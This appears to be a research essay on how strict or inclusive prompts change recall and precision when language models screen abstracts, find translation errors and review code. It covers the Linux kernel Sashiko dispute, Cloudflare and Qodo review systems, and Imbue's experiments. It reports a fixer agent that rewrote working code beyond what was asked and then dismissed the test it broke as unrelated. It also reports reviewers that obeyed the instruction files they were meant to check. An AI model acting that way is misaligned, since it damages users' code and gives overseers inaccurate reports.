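The best tests of strict and inclusive prompts outside code come from medicine. In a systematic review, researchers try to gather every study on a question. A database search may return thousands of papers, and someone has to read each title and abstract to decide which to keep. A model doing this job receives every abstract and must give a verdict on each. Because it doesn't have to search for anything, a strict prompt can lower recall only by changing how it judges a paper or what it does when unsure.

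Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested five versions of a screening prompt on six models, using 800 abstracts from 23 published reviews. The versions ranged from no push towards inclusion to an "extreme" one. A stronger push made the models keep more papers, and precision tended to fall as recall rose.

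The best version differed between models. GPT-4o balanced recall and precision best with the extreme version (91% recall, 82% precision), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so with no push (82% recall, 93% precision). Under the second-strongest version, GPT-3.5 kept every relevant paper but also kept 61% of the irrelevant ones. These models are old, but the result suggests that the same wording can set a different threshold in each model.

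*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) used a harder case, a review of early symptoms of psychosis. Human reviewers had included 71 of the 7,741 papers returned by the search. The models screened the abstracts once with the review's original criteria and once with a version that told them to lean towards inclusion when unsure.

| Model | Criteria | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept |
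|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Original | 31 of 71 | 159 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Inclusive | 60 of 71 | 1,896 |
| Gemini Flash | Original | 15 of 71 | 49 |
| Gemini Flash | Inclusive | 39 of 71 | 529 |

Grok's recall rose from 44% to 85%, but it let through about 60 irrelevant papers for each additional relevant one. Gemini let through 20. Few programmers would accept that many false alarms from a code reviewer, but they may be acceptable in a systematic review, because nobody looks again at a paper that the screening has removed. Researchers using Grok also still had three-quarters fewer abstracts to read.

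The push towards inclusion may not explain the whole increase, because Godhwani and Benrimoh also reorganized the criteria under headings and dropped one of the original exclusion criteria. However, both versions kept a rule that the model should include a paper only if it met every criterion, which may have weakened the effect of the push. The results for a third model, GPT-5 nano, are reported inconsistently, with recall rising in the table but falling in the text.

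In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tried 515 prompts on three older open models. The prompt with the highest F1 included an instruction to include papers "only if they definitively match" the criteria. With it, the models found 72% of the relevant papers and let through 34% of the irrelevant ones. With a plainer prompt that listed the same criteria, they found 77% and let through 38%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the demand for a definite match may explain little of the difference in results.

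The highest recall in that study, 98.8%, came from a prompt that gave no screening instructions, only the line "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and an output format. With this prompt, the models kept nearly everything, including 91% of the irrelevant papers. High recall after removing a filter therefore doesn't prove that the model is judging well.

Some screening tools already separate scoring papers from choosing which to keep. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tells the model "when in doubt, include" and asks it for the probability that each paper belongs in the review. The user then sets the threshold and can change it later, as in a two-stage code review.

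### Major and minor translation errors

Finding errors in a translation is closer to code review, because the model has to search the text. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations and rate each error from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical), with 4 and 5 counting as major. The researchers then tested how many of these errors different models found with different prompts.

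None of the first-pass prompts compared was simply a stricter version of another, but the two sets of rules for a second pass came close. In that pass, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own list of errors. One set of rules allowed it only to add errors it had missed, while the other also allowed it to edit the errors already on the list.

| | Recall | Precision | Recall on major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% |
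| Second pass, additions only | 58.4% | 40.5% | 80.3% |
| Second pass, additions and edits | 52.2% | 46.3% | 76.5% |

When the second pass could only add findings, it found more errors, including major ones, and raised more false alarms. Letting the model edit eliminated nearly all of both increases. The model dropped most of the additional major errors along with the doubtful ones.

The study also helps show how many serious problems a severity rule loses because the model rates them too low, which the research on code leaves open. Popov and colleagues counted the major errors each model found at any rating, and those it found and rated at least 3. The difference is the number of major errors that a filter set at 3 would remove, even though that threshold is one level below major.

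| Reviewer | Major errors found | Found and rated 3 or higher | Share of found errors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 45.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 12% |

A filter set at "major" would lose at least as many. DeepSeek lost the fewest of these five, but only because it rated so many errors as major: about six per translation, compared with the human expert's one. Only 15% of its major ratings matched a major error.

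The human expert lost almost as many errors as GPT-5.4, so part of the loss reflects disagreement between experts about what counts as major. These figures come from filtering finished lists, not from models told to report only major errors. The percentages also can't be applied to code, because bugs may be easier or harder to grade than translation errors.

The wording of the first prompt affected how many major errors the model found, even without a threshold. With a short prompt, GPT-5.2 found 46% of them. Full definitions of every type of error lowered this to 42%, and adding examples to the definitions raised it to 53%. Precision fell and rose along with recall, so the prompts probably changed more than the reporting threshold. The examples probably helped the model recognize errors.

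Searches up to early December 2026 found no study on detecting errors in scientific papers that reports recall for both a strict prompt and an inclusive one.

### Reviews of agent instruction files

Low recall can have causes other than a filter. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. These files are ordinary prose, so no compiler or test can show that a rule in them is wrong, outdated or unnecessary.

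The study collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files in 446 pull requests. Two people had confirmed that each concern was justified. Three AI products then reviewed the same changes with access to the full project. Two human judges counted a concern as found only if they could quote a passage from the AI review that raised it.

| Reviewer | Model | Concerns found | Recall |
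|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |

Together, the three found 6.9% of the concerns. Of Codex's 446 reviews, 141 were single-sentence dismissals, which could reflect a strict filter. These dismissals would explain little of its low recall if the concerns were spread evenly, because its recall on the other 305 reviews would be only about 1.9% even if all 25 concerns it found came from them. OpenCode and Claude Code wrote substantial reviews of the files and did little better.

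The kinds of concern the products missed also don't fit the explanation that a filter removed them. A rule against nitpicks would mainly remove remarks about formatting, but the products also missed at least 95% of the factual errors and all 38 references to things that didn't exist. The missed concerns weren't trivial either. Where the outcome is known, the people who wrote the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one found. The method partly accounts for the 71%, because a change by the author was one of the signs that a concern was justified.

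In one case, a file referred to an old `services/` directory that wasn't in the project. A human reviewer objected to this, but OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't have made OpenCode report the error, because it had treated the error as a strength.

Yang, He and Zhou didn't vary the products' built-in review prompts, so a threshold in one of them could still explain some misses. They suggest two other causes. Many of the concerns depend on knowing what the maintainers want, such as whether a rule should exist, and the project's files may not contain that information. The products also load instruction files as instructions to follow, and in several cases the reviewer followed the rules it was supposed to check.

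## When a short report is worth the findings it leaves out

Delivered recall counts every real problem in a report as if someone will read it. A reader who has seen too many false alarms or trivial remarks may stop reading and miss the serious findings.

Long before language models reviewed code, the makers of Coverity, a commercial tool that scans code for bugs, chose to raise fewer false alarms even when that meant finding fewer bugs. *Everyone insane or what?* (pm215, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, summarizes their experience. They considered a false-alarm rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. The first few reports mattered most, because users who saw bad ones there rejected the whole tool.

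### The dispute over Linux kernel reviews

In March 2026, Linux kernel developers began to argue over the same trade-off. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. It found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Gushchin, its creator, called it "rarely dead wrong" but admitted that it sometimes nitpicks or raises too many low-value issues.

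Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to hold back patches until their authors had resolved or refuted every question Sashiko raised. In an email to the list, Morton (2026) argued that a hit rate of 50% was "plenty high enough" to justify checking the output. He considered it a good trade if the project merged less code with fewer bugs as a result.

Morton then counted the replies to his own emails about Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the patch's author agreed that it needed changes, in two the author disagreed, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the same code, answered that this was at best 22 of 35, or 63%, and that Morton had counted a review as a success if even one comment in it was right. In Stoakes's experience, about half of the individual comments were valid. The two figures are compatible. If half of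 all comments are valid and the errors fall at random, a review with three comments has a 7 in 8 chance of including at least one valid comment, but somebody still has to check all three.

Stoakes also pointed out that many of the reported issues are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, and that a second run often raises new ones. He worried that a newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to fix bugs that don't exist. In the LWN thread *False positive identification rate* (2026), a reader called iabervon wrote that a convincing false alarm can lead a developer to add a bug. Another reader, Paf, replied that Sashiko was rarely wrong when it reported a bug without hedging.

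By May, at least one maintainer, Kozlowski (2026), was ignoring Sashiko's reviews completely. He estimated in *Stop false review statements* that 80–90% of its findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted them more than human reviews. Both figures are rough impressions, and they could both be right if the tool does much better on some parts of the kernel than on others.

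Some complaints may concern findings that are correct but unwelcome. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings by subject and found that about 9% concerned bugs that existed before the patch. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A rule against reporting existing bugs would spare patch authors from dealing with somebody else's mistakes, but it would also hide real faults, since some of these findings describe memory errors and race conditions.

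### When a finding is worth its reading time

A simple break-even calculation helps explain why Morton and Stoakes disagreed. Let p be the chance that a finding is real, V the time saved by catching the problem, and C the time needed to read and check the finding. Reporting it is worthwhile when

p × V > C, or p > C / V

The earlier rule for deciding whether to report a finding applies here, with the harm of a false alarm measured in reading time. Suppose a finding takes five minutes to check. If catching the bug would save two hours, the reviewer should report it whenever its chance of being real is above 5/120, or about 4%. If catching it would save only ten minutes, that chance must be above 5/10, or 50%.

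At Morton's hit rate of 50%, a finding is worth checking if catching the bug saves more than twice the checking time. That is easily true of a kernel bug that corrupts memory, if checking takes five minutes. But if an overworked expert needs two hours, catching the bug has to save more than four, and the time saved may be someone else's. Morton was weighing effort against benefits for the whole project, while Stoakes was concerned with how much work maintainers could handle.

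The formula treats each finding separately, which understates the case for filtering. Suppose a review has 22 candidate findings, each with a 60% chance of being real and taking five minutes to check. Two would save two hours each, and the other 20 would save ten minutes each.

| | Expected gain from one finding | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 0.6 × 120 − 5 = 67 minutes | 2 | 134 minutes |
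| Minor | 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 minute | 20 | 20 minutes |

Every minor finding passes the test, so after subtracting reading time, the full report is worth 154 minutes and a report with only the serious findings is worth 134. But the full report takes 110 minutes to read and the short one takes ten. If the reader reads every short report but throws away more than 13% of the full ones unread, the short report is worth more on average.

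V also depends on whether something else would catch the problem. A formatting error that an automatic check will reject has a V of almost zero, even if the reviewer is certain of it. In a sample configuration for its Code Review product, Anthropic therefore excludes anything that a project's automatic checks already enforce. Such exclusions shorten the report without letting more bugs through.

### Two companies that asked for less

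Qodo's *Effective AI code suggestions* describes how the company changed its review product. The first version allowed up to five suggestions per review and told the model to put serious bugs before style, but style suggestions still dominated. Adding exclusions such as "don't suggest documentation improvements" didn't help, and the model's importance scores were too inaccurate to separate the bugs from the rest.

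Qodo then told the model to suggest fixes only for "major problems and bugs" and to return an empty list if it found none. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose by 50%, and the share of pull requests in which they applied at least one rose by 11%. Qodo moved style issues to a separate check against rules that each customer writes.

A filter that only deletes suggestions can raise the acceptance rate by deleting unpopular ones, but it can't add suggestions that developers apply. So the 11% rise suggests that the model used the freed places for real bugs, that developers read the shorter reviews more carefully, or both. If the first explanation is right, the restriction improved the model's search for bugs. Qodo writes that bug detection improved but gives no recall figure, and other changes to the product could have contributed. The exclusions may also have failed because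 of the model Qodo used at the time, which the company doesn't name.

In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), another company, the internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare, describes its own system. Cloudflare first used a simple prompt asking a model to find bugs, and got a flood of vague suggestions and invented errors. Its current system runs up to seven specialized reviewers, and Cloudflare writes that most of the value in their prompts comes from telling them what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, has a list headed "What NOT to Flag", which covers theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions, extra layers of defense where the main one is adequate, and issues in code that the change doesn't affect. A coordinating model then merges duplicates and drops speculation, nitpicks and false alarms.

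In its first 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews and produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, which Cloudflare calls "deliberately low". The filter still lets through many minor findings. In a breakdown covering about nine-tenths of the findings, 55% are "suggestions", the lowest of three severity levels, and 5% are "critical".

Engineers can override Cloudflare's review system by commenting "break glass", and they did so on only 0.6% of changes, which suggests that they found few of its objections intolerable. The override rate doesn't measure missed bugs, since nobody needs to override a review that wrongly approves a change. Cloudflare publishes no recall figure, so its data can't be used to tell how many bugs the system missed because of its lists of things to ignore.

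### When another program acts on the review

A program that reads a review may act on every nitpick in it. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes the company's experiments with three agents working in sequence. The first wrote a fix for a programming task, the second reviewed it, and the third, the "fixer", changed the code in response to the review. Imbue scored the code with tests before and after the fixer's changes.

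On average, reviewing and fixing made no statistically significant difference to the scores, but it sometimes helped. In one task, the reviewer found two real issues, and all four versions of the fixer repaired them and passed the one test that the original code had failed.

In another task, Claude Opus had correctly repaired how a web browser reads color values. The reviewer asked only for more tests. The fixer, a Claude Sonnet model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It then dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. Imbue calls this "overreach". To measure it, the company had a reviewer check 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, mostly missing tests, and the fixer broke one. The sample is too small to estimate how often such damage occurs.

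Sonnet also changed more code when the review was longer, averaging 46 lines with full comments and 19 with only summaries. Opus averaged 11 and 9 lines, respectively. In the worst case described, the reviewer had found a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Working from the summary, Sonnet changed four lines, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the number of tests passed fell to 8.

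A severity rule would have prevented the damage to the color code by removing the request for tests. It might not have prevented the second failure. The typo and the unused code were easy to fix, while the memory leak, the most serious of the three findings, was hard to fix.

Imbue first told the fixer to fix the issues in the review, then tried softer instructions that let it skip some, such as fixing an issue only when confident that the fix was correct. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated the catastrophic failures, while Opus behaved much as before. These instructions went to the fixer and left the review complete, so a person could still deal with whatever the fixer had skipped. Imbue's results therefore support a threshold for acting on findings, but they don't show that the reviewer should have reported less.

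### Shorter reports with a complete record

People can also get a short report while the full list stays on record. Sashiko, for example, logs its reviews on a public website and by default sends none to the kernel mailing lists, though each group of developers can opt in (Christopherson, 2026). According to Theodore Tso (2026), the group responsible for the ext4 file system first had reviews sent only to the patch author and the maintainer. Once people were satisfied that false alarms were rare enough, the group decided to request reviews for the whole mailing list.

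Different readers can also get different reports. In a reply to Stoakes, Gushchin suggested sending every finding to a patch's author, who can easily correct a typo, and copying the maintainers only when there are serious concerns. He thought an earlier set of review prompts had led the reviewer to miss real issues by putting so much emphasis on avoiding false alarms, though he had no firm data.

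Another option is to cap minor findings and give only a count of the rest, as Anthropic's sample configuration does with nits. This limits reading time, and the count can link to the full list in case the model has rated a serious bug as a nit. The cap should apply only to minor findings. Qodo's first version limited the whole report to five findings, so each remark about style could take the place of a bug.

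### Exclusions that outlive their reason

Teams usually add an exclusion in response to a particular annoyance, and they may never remove it. The best evidence comes from security monitoring. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to a public collection of Sigma rules, which raise an alert when a computer's log entry matches a suspicious pattern. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion. For example, one rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks. Microsoft Defender antivirus upgrades kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts.

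Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against an attack technique as on rules where other rules also covered that technique, although only 71 exclusions were in the first group.

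Their explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alert. An exclusion stops the alert, so nothing prompts them to reconsider the exclusion. Persistence alone doesn't prove neglect, since some exclusions should be permanent, but many of these were risky. By choosing a suitable filename, an attacker without special privileges could imitate 64% of the file paths and names that maintainers had excluded.

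The same mechanism could apply to review prompts, although they are a different kind of text. A team might write "don't report race conditions" because its current model keeps reporting ones that don't exist. A newer model might identify race conditions correctly but also follow the instruction more closely, so the team would see no reports of them and have no reason to delete the line. Anthropic advises a monthly tuning session in which the technical lead rates the findings and caps the number of nits. The lead can't discover this problem by rating findings, because the model doesn't report the excluded ones.

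A team could record a date and a reason for each exclusion and occasionally run some reviews without the exclusion. It could also apply exclusions after the search, so that the harness can count the findings they remove. If that count rose suddenly after a change of model, the team would have a reason to investigate.

### Matching the rule to the use

The right threshold depends on what happens to a finding next. The rules below follow from the consequences of each mistake. None of the companies has compared these rules on the same set of findings.

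| Use | Main cost of a false alarm | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | A delayed change | Block only on severe, well-supported findings and show the others as comments |
| Advisory comment | Reading time and trust | Show anything that could cause wrong behavior, and cap and count the minor findings |
| Security audit | An expert's time | Record everything, including doubtful findings, and rank it |
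| Automatic fixer | New bugs in working code | Make only the fixes it is confident about and list the rest for a person |

Blocking a change can require much more confidence than commenting on it. If a blocked change takes an hour of work to deal with and catching the bug saves two, the reviewer should block only when the chance that the bug is real is above 50%. For a comment that takes five minutes to read, the chance needs to be above only about 4%. Cloudflare's system blocks a change for any critical finding or risk to production, but approves one with a single warning and leaves the warning as a comment. A later Cloudflare post, *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes a similar approach to new engineering standards, in which a newly approved standard produces only comments and can block changes only after a separate decision to enforce it.

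When comments are advisory, the threshold for reporting a finding can change with experience, as it did for ext4. A new reviewer might report only its most certain findings at first, because its early reports shape its reputation, and report more once people trust it.

A security audit justifies a much lower bar for reporting. If a vulnerability would take two working days to clean up and a candidate takes half an hour to check, checking is worthwhile when the chance that the candidate is real is above about 3%. The team has also set aside time for the results, so a long list is less likely to go unread. If there are more candidates than the experts can check, they can start at the top of a ranked list and return to the rest later. Excluding whole categories is riskier here than in everyday review, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the audit left out.

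An automatic fixer needs a threshold that accounts for how hard a finding is to fix safely, as well as whether it is real. For example, a memory leak that is certainly real can still be too difficult for a weaker model to fix safely. Imbue's results suggest giving such a model short descriptions of the findings and allowing it to skip some. The tests should also run again after each fix, and any failure should stop the change, even if the fixer labels the failure unrelated.
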